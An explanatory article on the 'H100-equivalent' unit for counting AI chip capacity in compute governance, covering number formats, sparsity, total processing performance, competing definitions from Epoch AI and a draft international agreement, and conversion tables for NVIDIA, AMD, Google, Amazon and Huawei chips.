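# The H100-equivalent: measuring AI computing capacity for compute governance

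## What AI computing capacity is and why rules count it

The H100-equivalent is a unit that expresses the computing capacity of any collection of AI chips as a number of NVIDIA H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Researchers use it to estimate how much AI hardware exists and who owns it. Some proposed international AI agreements use it to specify which groups of chips inspectors should monitor.

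An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations. NVIDIA's are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were developed from chips that draw images on screens. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a series called Trainium. All of them are used for neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights or parameters, often many billions of them. To process a sentence, the computer turns the words into numbers, multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer of the network, where the multiplication and addition are repeated.

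This arithmetic, done on grids of numbers, is called matrix multiplication. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications and nearly as many additions. Each entry in the result can be calculated independently, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once. Ordinary processors have far fewer of these units, which is why AI companies pay so much for specialised chips.

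### Operations, rates and training runs

A single multiplication or addition of this sort is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" means the computer stores the numbers with a decimal point that can move). FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip does it. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, partly because manufacturers write "FLOPS" for the rate. Chip speeds are given in TFLOP/s, trillions of operations per second. An H100 SXM, the version that plugs into large AI servers, has a rated peak of 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The capacity of a set of chips is the sum of their rated peaks.

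Real workloads fall short of the peak. Chips wait for data, or for each other, and some of them break down. The share of the peak that a workload achieves is its utilisation. Capacity, utilisation and time together give the total number of operations in a training run, its training compute. The European Commission (2025), in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, writes the relation as

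C = N × L × H × U

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the utilisation. One of the annex's examples is a small language model with a billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. That is 1.33 billion chip-seconds. At 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the product comes to about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the annex prints 6.5). The formula is indifferent to how the developer divided up the hours. A thousand H100s would have finished in about fifteen days, and a hundred would have needed five months.

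Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training text can check such a figure without knowing anything about the hardware. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Two of these run the model forward, and four work out how to adjust it. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text, the European Commission gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP this way. Neither method is exact, and the guidelines let developers report estimates with an error margin of 30%.

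### Number formats, and the doubled figures on data sheets

In 16-bit arithmetic, each number is stored in 16 bits. The number of bits limits how precise a stored number can be. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 distinct values, eight bits allow 256, and four bits allow 16. Format names usually combine the type of number with its length in bits. FP16 and BF16 are 16-bit floating-point formats, FP8 and FP4 are shorter floating-point formats, and INT8 holds 8-bit whole numbers.

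Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits, and the same wires carry more of them at once. Halving the bits roughly doubles the rate of calculation, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Neural networks tolerate this loss of precision surprisingly well in both training and use, provided that developers keep the sensitive steps in longer formats. Over time the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. A chip therefore has a separate speed rating for each format it supports, and a figure in TFLOP/s is close to useless without the format attached.

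Data sheets add a second trap. Many recent chips can skip some of the multiplications when the weights follow a fixed pattern of zeros, in NVIDIA's case two zeros in every group of four. This is sparsity, and on paper it doubles the rate. Manufacturers like to print the doubled figure. The rate without the trick is the dense rate, and it is the safer basis for comparison, since a developer has to prepare a model specially before sparsity is any help. The specifications that NVIDIA publishes for the H100 SXM show how far apart the figures lie:

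| Number format | Published rate, with sparsity | Dense rate |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 (a reduced form of 32-bit) | 989 TFLOP/s | about 495 TFLOP/s |
| FP16 and BF16 | 1,979 TFLOP/s | about 989 TFLOP/s |
| FP8 | 3,958 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s |
| INT8 | 3,958 TOPS | 1,979 TOPS |

The number 989 appears twice, once as a sparse TF32 rate and once as the dense FP16 rate, and only the FP16 figure is the one that matters here. An earlier data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) gives rounder numbers, 2,000 and 4,000 TFLOP/s, and a footnote explains that the rates without sparsity are half as high. Someone who compared one manufacturer's sparse figure with another's dense figure would be wrong by a factor of two before doing any arithmetic. (TOPS, trillions of operations per second, is the same idea as TFLOP/s for whole numbers, where no floating point is involved.)

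### Memory and interconnect

Besides doing arithmetic, an AI chip has to hold the model, which it keeps in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory in the same package. An H100 SXM has 80 GB of HBM. A model with 70 billion parameters in a 16-bit format takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least two such chips, however fast they are. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between HBM and the arithmetic units. At the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second, reading the whole memory once takes about 24 milliseconds.

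Interconnect is the set of links that carry data between chips and between servers. NVLink, NVIDIA's link between H100s, moves 900 GB per second. Large training runs spread one model over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave chips idle. A rate in FLOP/s doesn't account for link speed or the resulting idle time.

### Why governments look at hardware

Compute governance means steering AI through policy on computing power ("compute"). Governments already subsidise compute at home and restrict its export, and the United States has controlled sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for going further. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost,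 and no authority can recall it. Chips, however, are physical objects. While one company is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut others off. Large collections of chips also need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, which makes them hard to hide.

Chips are expensive, too, and few firms can make them. The H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. Epoch AI reports that TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. A regulator who wanted to count new chips would therefore have only a few companies to monitor.

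Counting the chips already sold is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how agreements on AI might be enforced, cites Epoch AI's figures on the world's frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could identify the owners of 15.7 million of about 20.2 million chips, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and reporting requirements should do better. Still, the claim that chips are "detectable" applies to big data centres and becomes weaker for smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden hardware to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

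Sastry and colleagues warn that governing AI through compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and they expect better algorithms to make any limit on hardware less effective over time.

### Two quantities that rules can limit

A rule about compute can limit the number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or the capacity of the hardware that someone holds, measured in FLOP/s. The H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity.

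Most law so far is about training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives its developer extra duties. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold, which dates from 2023. The American threshold may instead catch too few models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He warned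 that a threshold at that level could miss capable models. Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training compute is also awkward to audit, because the training happened inside a company's computers and people must first agree on what to include in the total. The European Commission wants developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples they threw away, but lets them leave out safety tests and failed experiments. It counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. An inspector can work out the capacity of a rack of chips from a parts list and a data sheet, without having to settle any of these questions.

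Capacity is also an imperfect measure, because it shows only what the owner could do. The same chips might be training a new model, answering customers' questions or standing idle, and a hardware limit applies in all three cases. This helps anyone worried about uses other than training, but it burdens owners who don't intend to train anything.

The formula for training compute links computing capacity to the time a training run takes. A thousand H100s at 50% utilisation would need about 234 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than six years to reach 10²⁶. Ten thousand would need 23 days and 234 days. A limit on capacity therefore limits training indirectly, by making a forbidden run too slow to be worth attempting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a capacity limit in this way. It would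 ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and support both rules with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents on any cluster outside a monitored facility. This approach works only while the training threshold is in the right place. If better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the operations, a tenth of the chips will do it in the same time, so the capacity limit becomes less effective, as the training limit does.

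### Counting chips and counting operations

Anyone who wants to limit or measure capacity still has to choose a unit, and the obvious candidates are poor. Counting chips is simple but inaccurate, because chips differ widely in capacity. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database covers more than 180 AI accelerators. NVIDIA's top chip of 2016, the P100, cost about a sixth as much as the H100, and the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 has the capacity of roughly a hundred P100s. Chips on sale at the same time also differ. By late 2025 NVIDIA had sold about half of all AI chips by number but accounted for over 66% of the capacity, so its average chip had about twice the capacity of its rivals' average chip. Chip counts can also understate growth in capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of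 Google TPUs shipped by its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% while their computing capacity doubled, because the newer chips were more powerful.

Adding up operations per second accounts for these differences, at least for a stated number format, but the result is hard to interpret. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has a 16-bit peak of 98.9 quintillion operations per second, and most people, including legislators, could not say whether that is a lot. Training totals are no easier. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) repeats *New York Times* figures of 18 quintillion calculations for GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and nearly an octillion for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The gap is easier to grasp in terms of a familiar chip. One H100 at half its 16-bit peak would complete GPT-1's total in about ten hours and GPT-6 Astra's in roughly 60,000 years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip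 Sales*, a database of chips sold, reports capacity in H100s because a reference chip is "much more intuitive than total operations per second".

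## What one H100-equivalent means

The H100 has a different speed in each number format, and NVIDIA sells it in several versions, so the chip's name alone doesn't define a unit. The two most important definitions use different measures. The draft agreement on superintelligence, which a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, compares chips by their 16-bit rate or by a measure from US export law. Epoch AI compares them by their 8-bit rate. Both definitions give the H100 a value of 1, but they can give different values for other chips.

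### The draft agreement's definition

In Article II of their draft, Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 SXM. They express that capacity in two ways, as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 "or" as a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The 989 is the chip's dense 16-bit rate. Anyone using it can convert another chip with a single division:

conversion ratio = the chip's dense FP16 rate in TFLOP/s ÷ 989

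A chip rated at 1,978 TFLOP/s has a conversion ratio of 2, so 500 of them make 1,000 H100-equivalents.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for the unit. They consider operations per second the most relevant property of an AI chip, ahead of others such as high-bandwidth memory, and they call the H100 a "fine and precedented measuring stick". Using the H100 as the reference chip is a convention, since within one number format a different chip would only multiply every result by the same constant. Ranking operations per second first is a claim about hardware, and they don't rely on it alone, since their definition of a cluster that needs monitoring also has a limit on memory.

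### Total processing performance

TPP comes from US export controls, where it helps to determine which chips need a licence. The formula is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the part of the US Commerce Department that runs those controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

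MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of this step, because it adds each new product to a running sum.

The 2 is there because the chip industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Doubling MacTOPS therefore gives the TFLOP/s figure on a data sheet. According to a reply in *A100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the 312 TFLOP/s rating of the A100, the H100's predecessor, consists of 156 trillion multiplications and 156 trillion additions per second.

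Scher and colleagues copy the formula with two clarifications. They specify "non-sparse" MacTOPS, so that a manufacturer's sparsity figures can't double the result, and they take the bit length from the numbers being multiplied, even if the running sum uses a longer format.

For an H100 SXM working in FP16, 989 TFLOP/s corresponds to 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. The TPP follows:

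TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

Someone who starts from the data sheet's 989 already has the factor of 2 and mustn't apply it again.

Multiplying by the bit length cancels most of the advantage that a chip gets from shorter numbers. At 8 bits the H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which differs from the 16-bit figure of 15,824 only because of rounding. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), a description of a research machine with 108 H100s, lists the 16-bit rate as 989.4 TFLOP/s, which would make the TPP about 15,830. The cancelling doesn't work for every format, however. In FP64, the 64-bit format used in scientific simulations, the H100 reaches only 67 TFLOP/s, for a TPP of 4,288. A TPP figure is therefore incomplete without the bit length or a rule for choosing it.

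The next definition in Article II deals with clusters and gives the capacity of sixteen H100s, which is 16 × 989 = 15,824 TFLOP/s. By an unlucky coincidence, the same digits appear two lines earlier as the TPP of one chip, where the 16 is the number of bits rather than the number of chips. Scher and colleagues distinguish the two by their units, TFLOP-bit/s for TPP and TFLOP/s for the rate, but the TPP thresholds in the US rule have no units, and people tend to quote them that way.

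Confusing TPP with TFLOP/s would be a serious mistake when enforcing a limit of sixteen H100s. An inspector who took 15,824 as the cluster's TPP limit would allow an owner only one H100. An owner who took 15,824 TFLOP/s as the size of one H100-equivalent would conclude that the limit allowed 256. The correct TPP for sixteen H100s is 253,184, which the draft also gives.

### Which H100

NVIDIA has sold the H100 in three main forms: the SXM module, a PCIe card for the expansion slot of an ordinary server, and the NVL, a later card with more memory. The PCIe figures below come from a data sheet NVIDIA issued in February 2023, and the NVL figures come from NVIDIA's current product page, which no longer lists the PCIe card.

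| Version | FP16 rate with sparsity | Dense FP16 rate | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SXM | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 1 | 80 GB |
| PCIe | 1,513 TFLOP/s | about 756 TFLOP/s | 0.76 | 80 GB |
| NVL (one card) | 1,671 TFLOP/s | about 835 TFLOP/s | 0.84 | 94 GB |

So an H100 isn't always one H100-equivalent. Someone with 20 H100 PCIe cards has 15.3 H100-equivalents, and would exceed a limit of 16 if an inspector counted cards but not if the inspector counted H100-equivalents.

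The NVL's original specifications are also easy to misread. When NVIDIA added the NVL to the data sheet in July 2023, the column listed an FP16 rate of 3,958 TFLOP/s and 188 GB of memory, which were totals for two cards joined together. A footnote explained this and called the figures preliminary. A reader who halved the rate for sparsity but missed the footnote would have counted a single card as 2 H100-equivalents. Even a reader who saw the footnote would have overestimated the card by today's figures, because the rate per card came to 1,979 TFLOP/s with sparsity, the same as the SXM, and NVIDIA now rates the NVL 16% lower.

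Other editions differ in smaller ways. NVIDIA's data sheet with rounded numbers lists 2,000 TFLOP/s for the SXM and 1,600 for the PCIe card, which would raise the PCIe card's ratio from 0.76 to 0.80. A treaty that relied on "the manufacturer's specification" would need to specify the edition or include an official list of ratios.

Specifying the SXM removes most of this confusion, but SXM modules also vary. Those in *Otus Supercomputer* have 94 GB of memory instead of 80, and their memory bandwidth is 2.4 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. Each still counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because its 16-bit rate is standard. The variant would matter only under a rule that also counted memory.

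### Wrong figures for the right chip

Even for the SXM version alone, it is easy to copy the wrong number. For example, 1,979 TFLOP/s is the H100's FP16 rate with sparsity, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the same figure as the dense FP8 rate. A document that gives the H100 "1,979 TFLOP/s" without further detail could mean either.

The table shows what several such mistakes would do to the H100 SXM itself, whose correct value is 1.

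| Mistake | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the reference rate with sparsity | 989 ÷ 1,979 | 0.5 |
| Taking the rate of the chip being converted with sparsity | 1,979 ÷ 989 | 2 |
| Taking its 8-bit rate with sparsity | 3,958 ÷ 989 | 4 |
| Counting multiply-accumulates as single operations | 494.5 ÷ 989 | 0.5 |
| Using the PCIe card as the reference chip | 989 ÷ 756 | 1.31 |
| Applying the factor of 2 twice in the TPP | 31,648 ÷ 15,824 | 2 |

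Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the first mistake would let an owner keep 32 H100s. The third would count an ordinary server with eight H100s as 32 H100-equivalents, twice the limit. Two mistakes can also cancel. Using the rate with sparsity for both chips gives the right ratio if sparsity doubles both rates, but a chip without the sparsity feature would count for half as much as it should.

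### Epoch AI's 8-bit definition

Epoch AI takes the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Either FP8 or INT8 will do. The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion in both, so the calculation is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × dense 8-bit rate ÷ 1,979

Epoch AI gives the example of Google's TPUv7. It performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

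Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed because it understands 8-bit formats to be in wide use now, both for running finished models and for training at the major laboratories. It chose the H100 as the reference chip for a separate reason, the chip's popularity in 2023 and 2024.

The case for 8 bits was weaker a few years ago, when few developers trained models that way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares machines built between 2019 and 2025, while training formats were getting shorter. Ranking each machine by its fastest rate would have overrated those from the early 2020s that supported 8-bit arithmetic. Using 16-bit rates would have missed the speed that companies gained by switching to 8 bits. The researchers couldn't date the switch either, because developers rarely disclose which formats they use.

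The analysis used 16-bit rates for its main trends, partly because 92% of the machines it covered had one. To decide which machines were large enough to include, it used the fastest rate in any format from 8 to 32 bits. The two methods produced mostly consistent trends, at least for hardware of that period.

For an estimate of capacity in 2026, 8 bits seems the better choice because it is closer to what the chips are doing. The draft agreement's counting rule also supports this choice. Scher and colleagues count the operations in a training run as either their FP16 equivalent or the raw total in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher. An H100 training in FP8 can therefore add up to 1,979 trillion operations per second to the official count, twice the 989 trillion in the definition of the unit. Using the 16-bit figure to estimate how long an unmonitored cluster would need to reach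 the training limit would give an answer twice as long as it should be.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses a chip's highest rating among formats of 8 bits or more, so 4-bit speed doesn't count. A chip with no 8-bit mode counts at its 16-bit rate, with no credit for the extra precision. Some manufacturers don't publish the necessary figure. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, the documentation assumes that the 8-bit rate is about twice the 16-bit rate. That is a reasonable guess, but it means that some conversions depend on a ratio one would want to check.

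### Where the definitions disagree

There are three ways to compute an H100-equivalent, using the 16-bit rate, the 8-bit rate or TPP. All three give 1 for the H100 itself (989 ÷ 989, 1,979 ÷ 1,979 and 15,824 ÷ 15,824), so checking a method on that chip doesn't show which definition somebody used.

For other chips, the answer depends on how much faster the chip gets when the numbers get shorter. The H100 doubles its rate between 16 and 8 bits. Any other chip that also doubles its rate has the same conversion ratio under all three methods. Epoch AI points out that this is the usual pattern, so that in most cases the choice of format doesn't matter. Four invented chips show when it does:

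| Invented chip | Dense 16-bit rate | Dense 8-bit rate | Ratio by 16-bit rate | Ratio by 8-bit rate | Ratio by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its rate at 8 bits | 1,978 | 3,958 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gains nothing at 8 bits | 1,978 | 1,978 | 2 | 1 | 2 at 16 bits, 1 at 8 bits |
| Quadruples its rate at 8 bits | 989 | 3,958 | 1 | 2 | 1 at 16 bits, 2 at 8 bits |
| Works only at 8 bits | none | 1,979 | none | 1 | 1 at 8 bits |

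The last column shows that TPP is a separate method only when combined with a rule about which bit length to use, for example the one that gives the highest TPP. Dividing a chip's 16-bit TPP by 15,824 is the same as dividing its 16-bit rate by 989 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits, it is the same as dividing the 8-bit rate by 1,978 trillion, which is Epoch AI's method apart from rounding. At 4 bits, it is the same as dividing the 4-bit rate by 3,956 trillion, a speed the H100 doesn't have because it doesn't support FP4.

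The "or" in Article II is therefore a problem, because Scher and colleagues join an FP16 rate and a TPP without ranking them or specifying the bit length for the TPP. Their definition of a cluster bases capacity on the sum of the chips' TPP, which suggests that TPP should prevail, but it doesn't give the bit length either. A company that owns twelve of the chips that quadruple their rate would have 12 H100-equivalents by the FP16 rate, which is under the limit of 16, but 24 by TPP at 8 bits, which is over it. The company could cite the text to show that it complies, and an inspector could cite the same text to show that it doesn't.

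Scher and colleagues could easily close the gap by applying their tie-breaker for training runs, "whichever is higher", to capacity as well. They describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses and leave many details to later annexes, so it would be unfair to treat the wording as final. Still, negotiators who copied the current definition would also copy its ambiguity, and they might not notice it until someone built a chip that exposed it.

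### How the phrase spread

People used the phrase before either definition existed. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced on Instagram that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* quotes him as adding "almost 600,000 H100s equivalents of compute if you include other GPUs". SiliconANGLE (2024) reported nearly the same wording on 18 January, with "around" instead of "almost". Two months later Meta (2024) repeated the figure on its engineering blog, promising computing power "equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s".

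Zuckerberg may not have coined the expression, but he brought it to a large audience without explaining the conversion. TechPowerUp's *Meta Will Acquire 350,000 H100 GPUs* (2024) subtracted the H100s from the total and concluded that Meta's remaining GPUs were worth 250,000 H100s. The actual number of GPUs depends on what "equivalent" meant. If they were all A100s, and Meta compared rated 16-bit speeds of 312 and 989 TFLOP/s, there would have been about 790,000 of them. In its February 2023 data sheet, NVIDIA advertised training up to nine times faster than on the previous generation, and in the July edition it advertised up to four times. At those ratios, the same 250,000 H100-equivalents would have been 2.25 million or 1 million A100s.

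Meta probably didn't use the advertised speed-ups, which NVIDIA had projected for particular large models, but the announcement didn't rule them out. The later definitions exclude them by comparing chips' rated peak performance and ignoring performance on any particular task. This makes the definitions less realistic but much easier to check.

Researchers gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2025. In April, Pilz and colleagues converted supercomputers into H100-equivalents by another rule, dividing a machine's rate in the lowest precision it supported by the H100's 8-bit rate. In November, the draft agreement used the unit in the text of a proposed treaty. Scher and colleagues reasonably called the unit "precedented", although the precedents didn't all use the same formula.

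Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on peak 8-bit rates. The technology news site The Decoder reported the figure in January 2026 in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. According to the same article, the H100's own share of NVIDIA's AI revenue had by then fallen below ten percent. Epoch AI's newer *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) applies the unit to the computing power that leading AI developers use, whether or not they own the chips.

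## Converting other chips into H100-equivalents

The number of H100-equivalents in a set of chips is one chip's dense peak rate divided by the H100's dense rate in the same number format, multiplied by the number of chips. The H100's dense rates are 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 TFLOP/s at 8 bits.

The A100 makes an easy first example. NVIDIA gives it a dense FP16 rate of 312 TFLOP/s, so

conversion ratio = 312 ÷ 989 = 0.32

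A server with eight A100s therefore has a capacity of 2.5 H100-equivalents, and a cluster of 1,000 A100s has about 315. The 8-bit calculation is 624 ÷ 1,979, which also gives 0.32.

Mistakes in the conversion usually come from reading the specifications, because NVIDIA doesn't present them the same way for every chip. Its A100 page lists the dense rate first, with the sparse rate next to it, while its H100 page lists only sparse rates. A reader who copied the first FP16 figure from each page would divide 312 by 1,979 and value the A100 at 0.16 H100-equivalents, half the correct value.

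### From boards and racks to single chips

For its newer chips, NVIDIA often publishes totals for a whole board or rack. It lists the HGX B200, a board with eight B200s, at 36 petaFLOP/s (36,000 TFLOP/s) in FP16. According to a footnote, this figure includes sparsity. Halving it to remove the effect of sparsity gives 18,000 TFLOP/s, and dividing by eight gives 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip. The ratio to the H100's 989 TFLOP/s is about 2.3.

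The same page covers boards with eight Rubin chips. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300 and followed the H100's generation, Hopper. The Rubin board's FP16 figure of 32 petaFLOP/s is dense, so it should be compared with the Blackwell board's dense figure of 18 rather than its sparse figure of 36.

Chip counts also depend on whether the unit is a die, a package or a "superchip". Each B200 or B300 is a package containing two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. In late 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a total of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute estimates chip sales, points out that he was counting dies, so the number of packages was three million. The ratio of 2.3 applies to a package, so multiplying it by six million would give twice the true capacity. NVIDIA also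 sells superchips, which join GPUs to an ordinary processor. It rates the Vera Rubin Superchip at 8 petaFLOP/s in FP16, or 8.1 H100-equivalents, but that superchip contains two Rubin GPUs, each worth 4.0.

A cluster with several kinds of chip needs a separate conversion for each kind. In June 2025 Colossus, a cluster belonging to the AI company xAI, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a US think tank. The H200 runs at the same speed as the H100. The GB200 is the rack version of the B200, with an FP8 rate of 5,000 TFLOP/s. By 8-bit rates, the sum is

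150,000 + 50,000 + (30,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 275,800 H100-equivalents

The GB200s made up 13% of the chips and 27% of the capacity.

### The main AI chips compared

The table converts individual chips into H100-equivalents by 16-bit rate, 8-bit rate and TPP, with the underlying figure in brackets. The rates are for dense computation, in trillions of operations per second. For TPP, the table uses the highest value across formats, as IFP does.

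The table uses NVIDIA's specifications for most NVIDIA chips and reported figures, mainly from Epoch AI, for the others. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the rate for AMD's MI300X. A dash in the 16-bit column means the source gives only 8-bit performance. Halving the 8-bit rate would fill the gap, but it would assume that chips run twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, which the table is supposed to test.

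| Chip | By 16-bit rate | By 8-bit rate | By TPP | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.32 (312) | 0.32 (624) | 0.32 (4,992) | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA H200 | 1.0 (989) | 1.0 (1,979) | 1.0 (15,832) | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA H20 | – | 0.15 (296) | 0.15 (2,368) | Reported by IFP and Epoch AI |
| NVIDIA B200, eight-chip board | 2.3 (2,250) | 2.3 (4,500) | 2.3 (36,000) | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA B300, eight-chip board | 2.3 (2,250) | 2.3 (4,500) | 3.4 (54,000) | NVIDIA |
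| NVIDIA B300, GB300 rack | 2.5 (2,500) | 2.5 (5,000) | 3.8 (60,000) | NVIDIA |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4.0 (4,000) | 8.8 (17,500) | 8.8 (140,000) | NVIDIA, preliminary |
| AMD MI300X | – | 1.3 (2,615) | 1.3 (20,920) | Reported by SemiAnalysis |
| Google TPU v7 | – | about 2.3 | about 2.3 | Reported by Epoch AI |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | about 0.66 | about 0.66 | Reported by Epoch AI |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.79–0.81 (780–800) | 0.76–0.81 (1,500–1,600, assumed) | 0.79–0.81 (12,480–12,800) | Reported by Epoch AI |
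| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.35 (345) | 0.26 (512) | 0.28 (4,493) | Reported by Epoch AI |

Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025, is missing because Epoch AI's methodology gives no rate for it. The H20 has a low ratio because it is a slowed-down Hopper chip that NVIDIA made for China to comply with US export limits.

In rows with more than one ratio, the ratios are the same except for the B300, Rubin and Siyuan 590. The B300 and Rubin ratios differ because of how the chips are designed, while the Siyuan 590 ratios probably differ because of bad data.

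### Testing the claim that format rarely matters

Epoch AI's claim that the choice of format rarely matters depends on chips doubling their speed whenever the number of bits is halved. We can check this with TPP, because a chip that follows this pattern has the same TPP in every format.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,824 | 15,832 | no 4-bit rate |
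| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300, GB300 rack | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The A100 fits exactly, since its rate doubles from 312 to 624 to 1,248 as the numbers shrink from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. The H200 also fits, apart from rounding. So does the B200, even though it supports FP4 and the H100 doesn't. A 4-bit mode isn't a problem as long as it is only twice as fast as the 8-bit mode.

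In the B300, the 4-bit mode is three times as fast. NVIDIA sells the chip in the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 of them. Dividing the rack's dense totals by 72 gives 2,500 TFLOP/s in FP16, 5,000 in FP8 and 15,000 in FP4. The two conversions are then

by 16-bit rate: 2,500 ÷ 989 = 2.5

by TPP: 15,000 × 4 ÷ 15,824 = 3.8

NVIDIA rates the B300 about 10% lower on the eight-chip HGX board, which reduces the results to 2.3 H100-equivalents by the 16-bit rate and 3.4 by TPP. SemiAnalysis lists the same two FP4 rates, 13,500 for the board version and 15,000 for the rack version. For both versions, the result by TPP is about 50% higher than by the 16-bit rate. The 8-bit rate gives a result similar to the 16-bit rate.

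NVIDIA makes a third comparison in a post for developers, which describes the B300's FP4 rate as 7.5 times that of the H100 and H200. The ratio compares 15 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits with about 2 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits. It fairly describes each chip's fastest mode, but it treats a 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one. Using it as a conversion ratio would count the B300 as three times as many H100-equivalents as Epoch AI's method does.

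Press coverage of the B300 shows that it can be wrong to assume a chip's FP8 rate is half its FP4 rate. At launch, NVIDIA had announced only the FP4 rate, 15 petaFLOP/s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* halved it and listed 7.5 for FP8, with a question mark. The guess was reasonable, since the pattern had held for the B200, but the real figure was 5. An analyst who trusted the guess would have valued the chip at 3.8 H100-equivalents by its 8-bit rate instead of 2.5.

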